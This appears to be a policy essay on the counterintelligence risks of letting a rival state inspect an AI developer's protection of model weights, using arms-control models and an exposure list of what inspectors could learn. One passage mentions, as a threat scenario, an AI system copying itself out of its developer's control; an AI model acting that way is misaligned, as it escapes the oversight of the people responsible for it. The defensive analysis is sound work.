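# Counterintelligence Risks of Foreign Inspection of AI Developers' Security

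## What a foreign security inspection is, and why states might want one

In a foreign security inspection of an AI developer, one state, or a body acting for it, checks whether a company in another state is protecting its most powerful AI systems against theft and tampering. The idea comes from arms control, where governments have long let foreigners onto military and industrial sites to confirm that the host is keeping a treaty. Inspectors who count missiles or sample chemicals will also notice the fences, guards and locks, but these are incidental to the visit, and the host can often keep them out of sight. To judge a developer's security, however, inspectors have to examine the security measures themselves. The better they understand those measures, the more useful their verdict is, but the more they also know about how someone might get past them.

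A developer mostly guards its model weights, a very large file of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Most of what the developer spent on computing power, data and research went into producing them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training or following the developer's rules on its use. Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. The developer may also keep copies in more than one place. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably confine them more and more to data centres. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves nothing to steal, so the question of inspection arises only for closed models.

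### The main terms

Security verification means checking another party's claim to have protected its AI systems against theft and tampering. The inspecting side is the state that checks, or on whose behalf others check, and the inspected side is the state whose developer is inspected. The claim needs to be specific. An inspector cannot test "our models are secure", but can work out what evidence to ask for if the claim is that "no single employee can remove a copy of the weights". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, treats turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as part of verification. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing. A visit by human inspectors fits most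 naturally under oversight.

Counterintelligence is the work of stopping foreign intelligence services from learning secrets or recruiting staff. An inspection raises both risks, because inspectors observe a developer's work and meet its staff. The industry is already very worried about recruitment. In November 2026 the board of the chipmaker Nvidia was investigating its chief executive after a press report of an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounted that China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets had leaked. The allegation is unproven, but it gives some idea of how a government might regard weeks of scheduled contact between a rival's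 officials and a developer's engineers.

Collateral information is anything an inspector learns beyond what the inspection was meant to establish. When inspectors count the missiles at a base, for example, the guard routine is collateral. The distinction is much harder to draw at an AI developer, because the guard routine is a large part of what a security inspection is meant to establish.

Inspections differ in who carries them out, what triggers them, and how deep they go. In a party-on-party inspection, the member states of a treaty send their own officials to inspect each other. The alternative is an inspectorate, a standing international body that employs or borrows inspectors, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Routine inspections follow a schedule or a quota, while a challenge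 inspection comes at short notice because one state suspects another of a breach. Inspectors may read documents and interview staff, walk through a site, or run a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A penetration test provides some of the most direct evidence of how well a defence works, but it also gives inspectors some of the most dangerous knowledge about that defence.

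States check many arms-control promises through national technical means, which are their own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception, that need no access from the other side. These tools help only a little in checking an AI developer's security. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but it cannot show who inside can open a file. A state could learn more from outside by trying to get into the network, but an agreement against theft would forbid that. Verifying security therefore depends more on the inspected side's cooperation than counting launchers from orbit does.

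### Why a rival's defences matter

A state has reason to care about security at its competitor's AI companies once both governments regard some class of model as too dangerous to spread. A thief needs only one copy, so both countries are only as well protected as the less secure developer. If a third state or a criminal group steals the weights from a Chinese company, Americans face the consequences too, and the same is true in reverse.

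The list of possible thieves is also growing. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model theft, warns of sophisticated state hackers and of attackers with fewer resources whom AI models will increasingly empower. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to secure American systems against the strongest attackers. The essay *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes what might follow a failure. In one scenario, a hostile state uses a stolen frontier model in its army, surveillance and economy and builds a lasting totalitarian order. In another, an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and spreads. This second possibility gives foreign governments a further interest in developers' security, because some of the barriers against theft also prevent a model from escaping.

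A government that promises to keep its developers' weights safe may be sincere but wrong, because a developer may not know of a weakness, or of a theft that has already happened. In a missile treaty, by contrast, the main worry is lying, since a government generally knows how many missiles it has. An unchecked promise about security therefore leaves doubts about both honesty and competence, and trust between the governments does little to settle doubts about competence. Strong security also costs money and slows researchers down, so a state that adopts it will want some evidence that its competitor is doing the same.

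Other agreements may come to depend on this one. If two states agree to delay or restrict a dangerous model, a stolen copy in a third country undoes the restriction even if both keep their word. Shih and colleagues argue more generally that verification lets countries pursue shared safety commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them, and that it could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the United States and China can cooperate. Weight security looks like a strong candidate for such cooperation, because both sides lose if a third party gets the model.

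A serious objection is that a state with a capable intelligence service may privately prefer its rival's developers to stay easy to steal from. It genuinely wants them to have good security only if it fears the model spreading to others more than it values its own chance of getting a copy. Some governments will sometimes meet that condition, but the inspected side cannot reliably tell whether it is dealing with one of them. A state that wants to steal the model has every reason to give the same reasons for an inspection as a state that wants to prevent theft.

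### The rival as checker

The United States openly accuses China of stealing AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported in May on a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, which accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These accusations come from an interested party, but for the design of an inspection, the belief matters almost as much as whether it is true, because the inspected side will decide how much access to grant based on what it suspects. A Chinese official considering a visit by Americans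 would have to weigh the same suspicions about American intelligence agencies.

An inspector who takes nothing during the visit can still learn where a later intelligence operation should begin. Access that shows compliance can also help the inspecting side attack or outcompete the inspected side. This tension, the transparency–security trade-off, affects every choice about an inspection. It is made worse by the fact that the people best able to judge whether a site could withstand a first-rate intelligence service have often trained in or alongside one. A state that insists on inspectors without such a background may get inspectors who cannot tell a strong defence from a weak one.

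### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. According to a summary by Irregular, one co-author's security company, the report identifies 38 distinct routes of attack and assesses how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It then defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state services, and SL5 those services' top-priority operations.

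Later work has extended the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, turns the highest level into requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the framework from weights to know-how, the methods and design choices that make models better. It defines five "insight security levels" and identifies 44 routes of attack. Unlike weights, know-how does not sit in a single file, and some of it can be passed on through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, both of which are hard to avoid during an inspection.

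Inspection by a rival state is more awkward at the highest security level. A developer that claims SL3 claims to withstand criminals and insiders, and a foreign government checking that claim is, at least in principle, neither. SL5 is a claim to withstand the best intelligence services in the world, so if the United States and China inspect each other's developers at that level, each inspector works for one of the attackers the security is meant to stop.

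### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They held a first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which make the same commitments, although the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident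 channel*, 2026).

The United States and China already disagree about international institutions. Kratsios responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the White House announcement, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, alongside continued exchanges with the United States. Anyone proposing an AI inspectorate would immediately face this disagreement.

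Neither government's published plans for the November exchange proposed anything close to inspection. Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, The Straits Times reported. In China, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) on what the dialogue would discuss, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed common standards for grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in wider international exchanges. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also reported a suggestion by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Such exchanges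 would reveal far less than an inspection of a developer's defences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the next exchange as set for November. There appears to be no public report of a separate session that month. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

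Reporting on these talks from September to early December 2026 describes no agreement that would let foreign inspectors examine an AI developer's security. At most, a government would learn through the incident channel that something had gone wrong in the other country, after it happened and from the other government's own account.

The closest development to a foreign security inspection is domestic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors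 to finish. The pledges also concern model safety, which is mainly about how a model behaves and only partly about whether an outsider could steal it. A foreign government might one day accept an auditor's security report instead of making its own visit, but it would have to trust a reviewer whom the inspected company had chosen and paid, under a programme whose task force the US Director of National Intelligence chairs.

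## Judging whether any level of access is acceptable to both sides

Before two governments argue about who should inspect an AI developer or which rooms to open, they need to know whether any level of access would be acceptable to both. The inspecting side has to see enough to believe the result, while the inspected side has to keep enough hidden that the visit does not make it easier to steal from. There may be no level of access that meets both needs. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model of when one exists.

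Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states seldom agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and they could often agree to the same outcome without it. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. They argue that states refuse because such thorough inspection would also show the rival how to defeat them.

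### The model

In the formulas, A is the inspecting side and B is the inspected side. In each period they divide something worth 1 in total. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining. An invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up by A all count as "conflict" in the model. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. B can then pay to try to arm in secret. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it and B can demand more from then on. If it fails, A may or may not notice. Monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm.

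Access makes A more likely to notice. It may also improve the outcome of a conflict for A and worsen it for B, since inspectors can recruit sources or find weak points. The model includes the transparency–security trade-off through this second effect.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | worth today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |
| k | cost to B of one attempt at arming | 0.2 |
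| λ | chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ_c | chance that A detects a failed attempt without access | 0.3 |
| τ_o | the same chance with access | to be found |
| W_n^B | value of conflict to B once it has armed | 12 |
| W_c^A, W_c^B | value of conflict to A and to B if B is unarmed and closed | 12.5 and 6 |
| W_o^A, W_o^B | the same values if B is unarmed and open | depends on access |

The values in the right-hand column are invented. With δ at 0.95, everything the two sides will ever share is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

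Under Proposition 1, if the two sides make no deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A may respond with conflict. Whether A does so can be worked out from a formula in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix. If A tolerated B's arming, the attempts would use up an expected 0.83, leaving 19.17 of the 20 to share. Together the two sides would accept no less than 21.17 (12.5 for A and 8.67 for B), so conflict follows. Conflict is worth 18.5 to them together, so a deal would save 1.5, which is the surplus S in the formulas.

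In this outcome, A already knows that B is arming, but B still refuses access because openness would weaken it in the coming conflict. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of guilt, a point that American officials largely missed about Iraq before the 2003 war.

### A deal without access

Proposition 2 gives the condition for a "closed" deal, which relies on what A can detect from outside:

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

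The left side is the penalty B should expect for cheating, which is the surplus B could lose multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes known or because it fails and A detects it. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. V_p^B is what B is left with if A catches and punishes it, which is 6 here. The deal holds if the expected penalty is at least as large as the temptation.

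In the example, the penalty is 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) × 1.5, or 0.63, and the temptation is 0.95 × 0.2 × 6 − 0.2, or 0.94. Because the temptation exceeds the penalty, B would cheat, and no closed deal exists. For one to exist, A's chance of detection would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.57. By Corollary 1, a closed deal exists exactly when A can detect enough from outside to outweigh B's temptation to cheat. This condition is hard to meet for AI security, because satellites and other national technical means reveal so little about it.

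### A deal with access

An "open" deal has to meet two conditions, which together make up Proposition 3. The transparency requirement sets a floor under access. It has the same form as the condition for a closed deal, with τ_o in place of τ_c, except that A may now punish a cheat by starting a conflict while B is still exposed. The security requirement sets a ceiling:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

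The left side adds up what the two sides could get by openly breaking the deal. A could exploit what it has learned and start a conflict, which is worth W_o^A. B could expel the inspectors and try to arm; if that failed, it would get its no-deal value, V_c^B. The 1 is the current period's value, which they have already divided. If these payoffs add up to more than the total available, no way of sharing it will keep both sides in the deal.

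Under Corollary 2, if access gives A no advantage in a conflict, some level of imperfect access always supports a deal. This holds however tempting cheating is, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon, because enough access would reveal the attempt at once and leave A no worse off than without a deal. Corollary 3 reintroduces the trade-off. When outside monitoring is too weak, a deal then exists if and only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

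Suppose now that access moves value in a conflict from B to A at a constant rate, s. At s = 1, raising A's chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.5 makes conflict worth 0.2 more to A and 0.2 less to B.

| Slope s | Floor on detection | Ceiling on detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | none | yes |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.81 | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.47 | no |

At s = 1, the transparency requirement reduces to 0.285 + 1.14τ_o ≥ 0.883 + 0.19τ_o, which gives the floor of 0.63. The security requirement reduces to 19.515 + 0.95(τ_o − 0.3) ≤ 20, which gives the ceiling of 0.81. At s = 3, the transparency requirement becomes 0.285 + 1.14τ_o ≥ 0.769 + 0.57τ_o, and the security requirement becomes 19.515 + 2.85(τ_o − 0.3) ≤ 20.

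The ceiling falls as the slope steepens because the deal fails if more than about 0.51 out of 20 in advantage is transferred, whatever the slope. At the floor, B loses 0.33 when s = 1 but 1.65 when s = 3, more than three times that limit. A steeper slope also raises the floor, because conflict becomes more attractive to A, giving it less reason to be generous to B, while B's gain from successful cheating stays the same. With these numbers, the floor and ceiling meet at a slope of about 1.42, and no deal is possible at any steeper slope.

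Coe and Vaynman point out that states can vary the sites inspected, the frequency of inspections and the notice given, and that the trade-off is more severe for some of these than for others. Their appendix also considers a case in which both states can arm and inspect. In that case, a trade-off that is too severe for either state prevents a mutually open deal. This matters for unequal rivals, because a large gain to one state from inspecting cannot make up for its partner losing too much from being open.

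### Evidence from the interwar years and the Cold War

The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, but reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how much outsiders could see. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about a new one without inspections. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use, so limits on them would have needed intrusive visits. Britain resisted such visits because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspectors had exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

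Britain had no forbidden weapons to hide, but it worried that inspectors would find out how weak its defences were. Its situation is therefore a closer match for a security inspection than most cases in arms-control history.

The United States and the Soviet Union recognised the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate observed that freer inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but expose more American secrets. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972. By then, satellites could count launchers without anyone entering a base. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to track from orbit. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept these at home, so the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty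 provided for narrower access.

Soviet political leaders also changed their estimate of the danger. According to the appendix by Coe and Vaynman, they came to think that their generals were mainly hiding disorganisation, and that exposing it would embarrass the army without altering the balance of power. A government considering an AI inspection should likewise ask whether a developer's objections protect the model or the developer's reputation. The two are harder to separate at an AI company, because knowing that a security team is disorganised could help a thief.

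This record makes the trade-off hard to dismiss, because the arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine, including the one with Iraq, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But they judge how severe each trade-off was mainly from what officials said and wrote, without measuring it, and officials may cite spying when they dislike an agreement for other reasons. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also later explained SALT differently in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), giving more weight to a change in the rockets. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in silos and no longer looked like space-launch rockets, so the Americans could tell them apart without going inside.

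### Whether a security inspection has a steep slope

Coe and Vaynman wrote about weapons, so applying their model to the theft of AI model weights is an extension. Here, B cheats by letting security slip below the level it promised, and access helps A by improving its odds of stealing the weights later. The central assumption, that A cannot commit to forgetting what its inspectors saw, carries over easily. Ignoring the cost of running the inspections is also still reasonable, since it is small compared with the value of the models.

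Other assumptions fit less well, and several of the differences make a deal harder. In the model, A profits from its knowledge by starting a conflict, which is costly and ends the deal. A state that learned how to reach a rival's weights might instead copy them secretly and keep attending inspections, so the true ceiling is probably lower than the formula suggests. In the model, B can also recover its secrecy by expelling the inspectors. Real inspectors would leave with their knowledge of the defences, and B would have to rebuild whatever they had understood.

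Cheating on security also differs from cheating in the model, where B pays to arm and then reveals the weapon to gain bargaining power. A developer that skimps on security saves money and has no reason to reveal the weakness, so A cannot count on learning about successful cheating. But weak security also exposes B to every other thief, which should make cheating less tempting. The model omits developers that mistakenly believe their defences are sound. It also omits false alarms, even though two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a system is safe. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

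The model assumes that the information revealed by inspection never benefits B, but a security inspection might find a hole that B did not know about and could then close. This flattens the slope only if B learns of the hole at least as early as A does, and B could get much of the same benefit by hiring its own testers.

Most of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe trade-off are present at AI developers. They expect the trade-off to be severe where other secrets are kept in the same place as whatever is being inspected, especially at sites involved in a state's security. They contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which might require inspecting many military bases. A developer's security systems control outside access to nearly everything else the company wants to protect.

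Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes between two kinds of information that inspectors learn. Some of it isn't needed to prove compliance, and better tools or rules can keep it from them. But sometimes the fact that proves compliance is also the vulnerability, and no tool can remove that trade-off. A state that reveals its bases to show that they hold no banned weapons, for example, also gives inspectors a list of targets. The distinction matters more for security than for most weapons because much of a security inspection involves this trade-off. An inspector who confirms that a barrier works by studying its design has learned the design. The problem is smaller for narrow claims. An inspector could perhaps confirm that two people must approve any copying of the weights without learning how the whole network is laid out.

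### Civilian and military AI

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 kinds of armament technology by two properties to explain why states control some and not others. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and "integration" is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and each inspection reveals more about other things when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons and drones, fall into what they call a "dead zone", where almost no arms-control agreements have emerged. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

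One of these problems alone can be manageable, as nuclear technology shows. A civilian enrichment plant looks much like a military one, so inspectors need intrusive access. But nuclear plants are separate from most of a country's forces and industry, so a government can admit inspectors without exposing much else.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Their forecast concerns limits on military AI, for which inspectors must distinguish military uses from civilian ones. That distinction hardly matters for security, because an inspector can check whether anyone can steal a set of weights without knowing whether the model plans battles or answers customers' emails. Integration is still just as much of a problem, because the same buildings, staff and access controls may protect both commercial products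 and government work. Good and bad security can also look alike from outside, so inspectors still need to look closely.

As an alternative, they suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities. For weights, states would ban theft and respond when it happens, without inspecting anyone's defences. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. This is a serious drawback for weights, since a victim has no reliable way to recall a stolen copy.

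### How suspicion can raise the demand for access

The worked example treats the floor and the ceiling as fixed. In the essay *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that negotiations can raise the floor and lower the ceiling. Fear of spying leads the inspected side to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying.

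Daley takes an example from the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification.

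AI can speed up the cycle. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also lets them extract more secrets from records that once looked harmless. A series of routine reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, particularly when combined with satellite images and hiring data. The inspected side also has to consider what future systems could find in the data it hands over today. In the model's terms, the slope can become steeper after the two sides have signed.

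This argument rests on history and has not been tested on an AI agreement. Daley developed it for a different case, a US–Chinese deal to declare large training runs in advance. The cycle can also reverse, as it did in the INF talks when both governments reassessed the risks and settled for less access than the United States had first demanded. Security inspection may be more prone to the cycle than missile counting, because someone can always imagine another way into a computer system, which gives opponents another reason to call the evidence inadequate.

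Daley proposes a design rule, "filterability", to slow the process down. The monitoring system should use technical and institutional means to keep the answer about compliance separate from everything else. The inspected side should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not have seen. The idea builds on what *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls "demonstrable control" over information. A fixed camera offers a good deal of this control, because both sides can agree where it points and how sharp the picture is. A human inspector offers much less, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot find out what the inspector remembers.

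Daley cautions that it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of AI chips could meet the standard against a hostile state, that some leakage is unavoidable, and that filtering does not address what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Security is probably a harder case than chip use, because judging a defence depends on the details that the defender wants to hide. With chip use, an inspector could at least in principle count computing operations without learning what the computation is for.

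### Whether a narrow enough check removes the trade-off

Optimists reply that all this assumes inspectors must look around. If the inspecting side receives only a trustworthy yes or no, the slope falls to zero and, by Corollary 2, some deal is always possible. Coe and Vaynman themselves allow that a third party that reported only whether a state was complying would, in principle, avert the trade-off, although both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out. An article in Lawfare suggests that cryptography could serve a similar purpose between the United States and China. One state would run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result was genuine, while the other would see only the result.

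The INF Treaty provides a precedent. Inspectors at a Soviet factory had to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked much like it from outside, and radiation equipment let them do so without opening the canisters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that this worked because the equipment took a physical measurement that trained experts could check against an objective standard. The paper finds no comparable method for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm. Some aspects of security can be measured, such as whether a data centre has an undeclared network connection, but no instrument measures security as a whole.

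A narrow answer can also be dangerous. A thief who learns that a developer has failed a security test knows that an attack is worth trying, and a failure on a narrower test locates the weakness more precisely. By contrast, learning that a missile is of the permitted type does not help anyone destroy it. The yes-or-no check removes most of the trade-off when the developer passes. When the developer fails, the inspected side needs time to repair the fault before its rival hears about it, and the rival has to accept not being told for a while.

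Narrow checks also detect less. In the worked example, even a check that leaks nothing has to raise the chance of detection to 0.57. Proof that one point of entry is secure will not do that if there are many others. Several narrow checks together might, but the list of checks would then begin to reveal how the developer's security is laid out.

The reply can be useful without succeeding completely. With the invented numbers, a deal becomes possible once the slope drops below 1.42, which is still well above zero. Engineers are already working on ways to limit what a check reveals, though neither of the two examples here tests how well a developer guards its weights. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a design for monitoring existing data centres between rival states. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*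 (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a scheme that commits a state to a full declaration but reveals it in stages.

On this evidence, a rival state's general inspection of a developer that claims to withstand the best intelligence services would probably help an attacker too much, relative to the confidence it adds, to be acceptable. Checks of a few specific claims have a better chance. For each check, a negotiator can compare how much it would add to confidence in the developer's security with how much it would help someone trying to break in.

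## Listing what inspectors would learn and how a thief could use it

A government cannot weigh a check's benefits against its dangers without knowing what the check would reveal. Before negotiating, the inspected side should therefore write an exposure list of everything a capable inspector would learn. The developer knows how its own systems fit together, but it needs help from the host state's counterintelligence service, which has a better idea of what the rival already knows and is looking for.

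One workable method is for the compilers to go through the proposed visit hour by hour, writing down what a trained observer could learn from every document, room, screen and conversation. Suppose inspectors watch two employees approve the copying of some weights. They learn that the approval rule exists, which is the point of the visit, but also who the employees are, where they sit and how busy the corridor is at that hour. The compilers then ask which stage of a theft each item would help: choosing a target, getting in, moving through the network or building, removing the copy, avoiding detection, or recruiting an insider. They also estimate how long the item would stay useful and whether the developer could change it after the visit.

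The finished list is a guide to the developer's weak points, so the inspected side has to keep it from the other delegation. Its negotiators can argue for limits based on the list, such as a ban on recording staff names, without revealing how they arrived at them.

### What each kind of information is worth to a thief

The time spans below are rough estimates that a developer would replace with its own. Passwords appear only for comparison, since no sensible agreement would allow inspectors to see them.

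| Information | Stage of a theft it mainly helps | How long it stays useful | Can the developer change it after a visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Entry | Until replaced | Yes, in minutes |
| Known unfixed weaknesses | Entry, movement | Until repaired | Software often within days or weeks; hardware sometimes only by replacing it |
| Alarm coverage and response times | Removal, avoiding detection | Months | Settings quickly; guard numbers and travel distances slowly |
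| Where weights are stored and who can reach them | Choosing a target, recruitment | Weeks to months | Permissions within hours; storage sites more slowly, since few can run the largest models |
| Network layout | Movement, removal | Months to years | Slowly and at great cost |
| Suppliers | Choosing a target, entry | Often years | Slowly, and installed equipment stays in place |
| Building layout | Entry, avoiding detection | Years | Hardly, though rooms can change use |
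| Staff names, roles and grievances | Recruitment | Years, even after a change of job | Access yes; a person's identity and history no |

Knowing the network layout helps a thief more if the defences rely on secrecy. The entry for unfixed weaknesses includes anything found in a penetration test.

Showing inspectors a detail of a developer's security does little harm only if the developer can change that detail afterward without invalidating their findings. It can change passwords this way, but if it redesigns its network, the findings no longer describe the network in use. The developer must therefore either keep the design that foreigners have studied or invite them back to study the new one.

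Information about staff is the hardest entry to deal with. An inspector who spends a week with a security team will probably notice who is overworked, who resents a manager and who has money worries. The developer can revoke an employee's access, but that may mean losing a valuable person, and it does not know which employees the inspector noticed.

### Published warnings about data-centre inspectors

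*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of joint work and rates verification research as one of the two less risky, but warns that inspectors in data centres could gather detailed information about the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities. Inspectors who came only to confirm the amount of computing power might also learn what types of security system the site uses.

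A host could steer those inspectors away from its security systems, but it could not do this with inspectors sent to assess those systems. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers must keep their specific protective measures confidential. They suggest that countries work together on general standards for securing weights, as long as this does not reveal vulnerabilities in existing systems. Their fairly favourable view of verification therefore applies to joint research into methods and does not extend to inspecting a working site.

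*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise cautions that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information. It describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI computing, including interviewing a developer's staff. Interviews need little new technology, so states could begin them sooner than they could install trustworthy monitoring devices. But interviews also expose the information in the last row of the table, because an interviewer who looks for inconsistencies and signs of strain learns much of what a recruiter would want to know.

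Both papers discuss what could happen, and neither cites a case in which inspectors at an AI data centre passed on such information. The warnings are good reason to list an item, but they don't show how likely a rival is to use it.

### What inspectors add to what a rival already knows

A rival state already has some information about AI developers before any inspection. Satellites show where the large data centres are and roughly how much power they draw. Job adverts often name the software a company runs and the teams it is expanding, and suppliers know what equipment they delivered. Intelligence agencies add information from human sources and intercepted communications. Baker and colleagues list intelligence work, satellite images and open sources as ways to check an agreement, but the same sources also help a state planning a theft.

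Marginal exposure is the help that an inspection gives a thief beyond what the thief already has. If a rival already has a building's floor plan, an inspector who sees the building adds little. In Coe and Vaynman's model, marginal exposure makes the slope steep. A government that counts everything inspectors see as a loss will overestimate the slope and may refuse an inspection it could safely accept.

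Court papers can also add to what is publicly known. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (October 2026) described what people discussed in one of the company's executive conference rooms, including research, technical progress and dealings with governments. Anyone can now read this, so an inspector who learned the room's purpose would add almost nothing to what is public, unless OpenAI has since moved its meetings.

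The inspected side has to guess what the rival already knows. It will give away real secrets if it overestimates that knowledge, and fight to protect information the rival already has if it underestimates it. Its counterintelligence service may know that the rival has certain information but be unwilling to tell the developer, because that could reveal how the service found out. Inspectors can also confirm what their government only suspected. For example, a spy's report that a company keeps its weights at a certain site may be wrong or planted, and an official visit can show whether it is true.

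### How harmless items combine

A thief who had a maintenance schedule, a floor plan and a staff rota could work out when a sensitive area is almost empty, even though each document may look too dull to protect on its own. Anyone who assesses each item on the exposure list separately will miss this risk.

Suppose a thief has to find out which site holds the weights and recruit somebody who can reach them. The figures are invented, and the two chances are independent, so multiplying them gives the chance of doing both.

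| What the rival has | Chance of finding the site | Chance of recruiting an insider | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sources only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Outside sources and the site's location | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Outside sources and a list of staff roles | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
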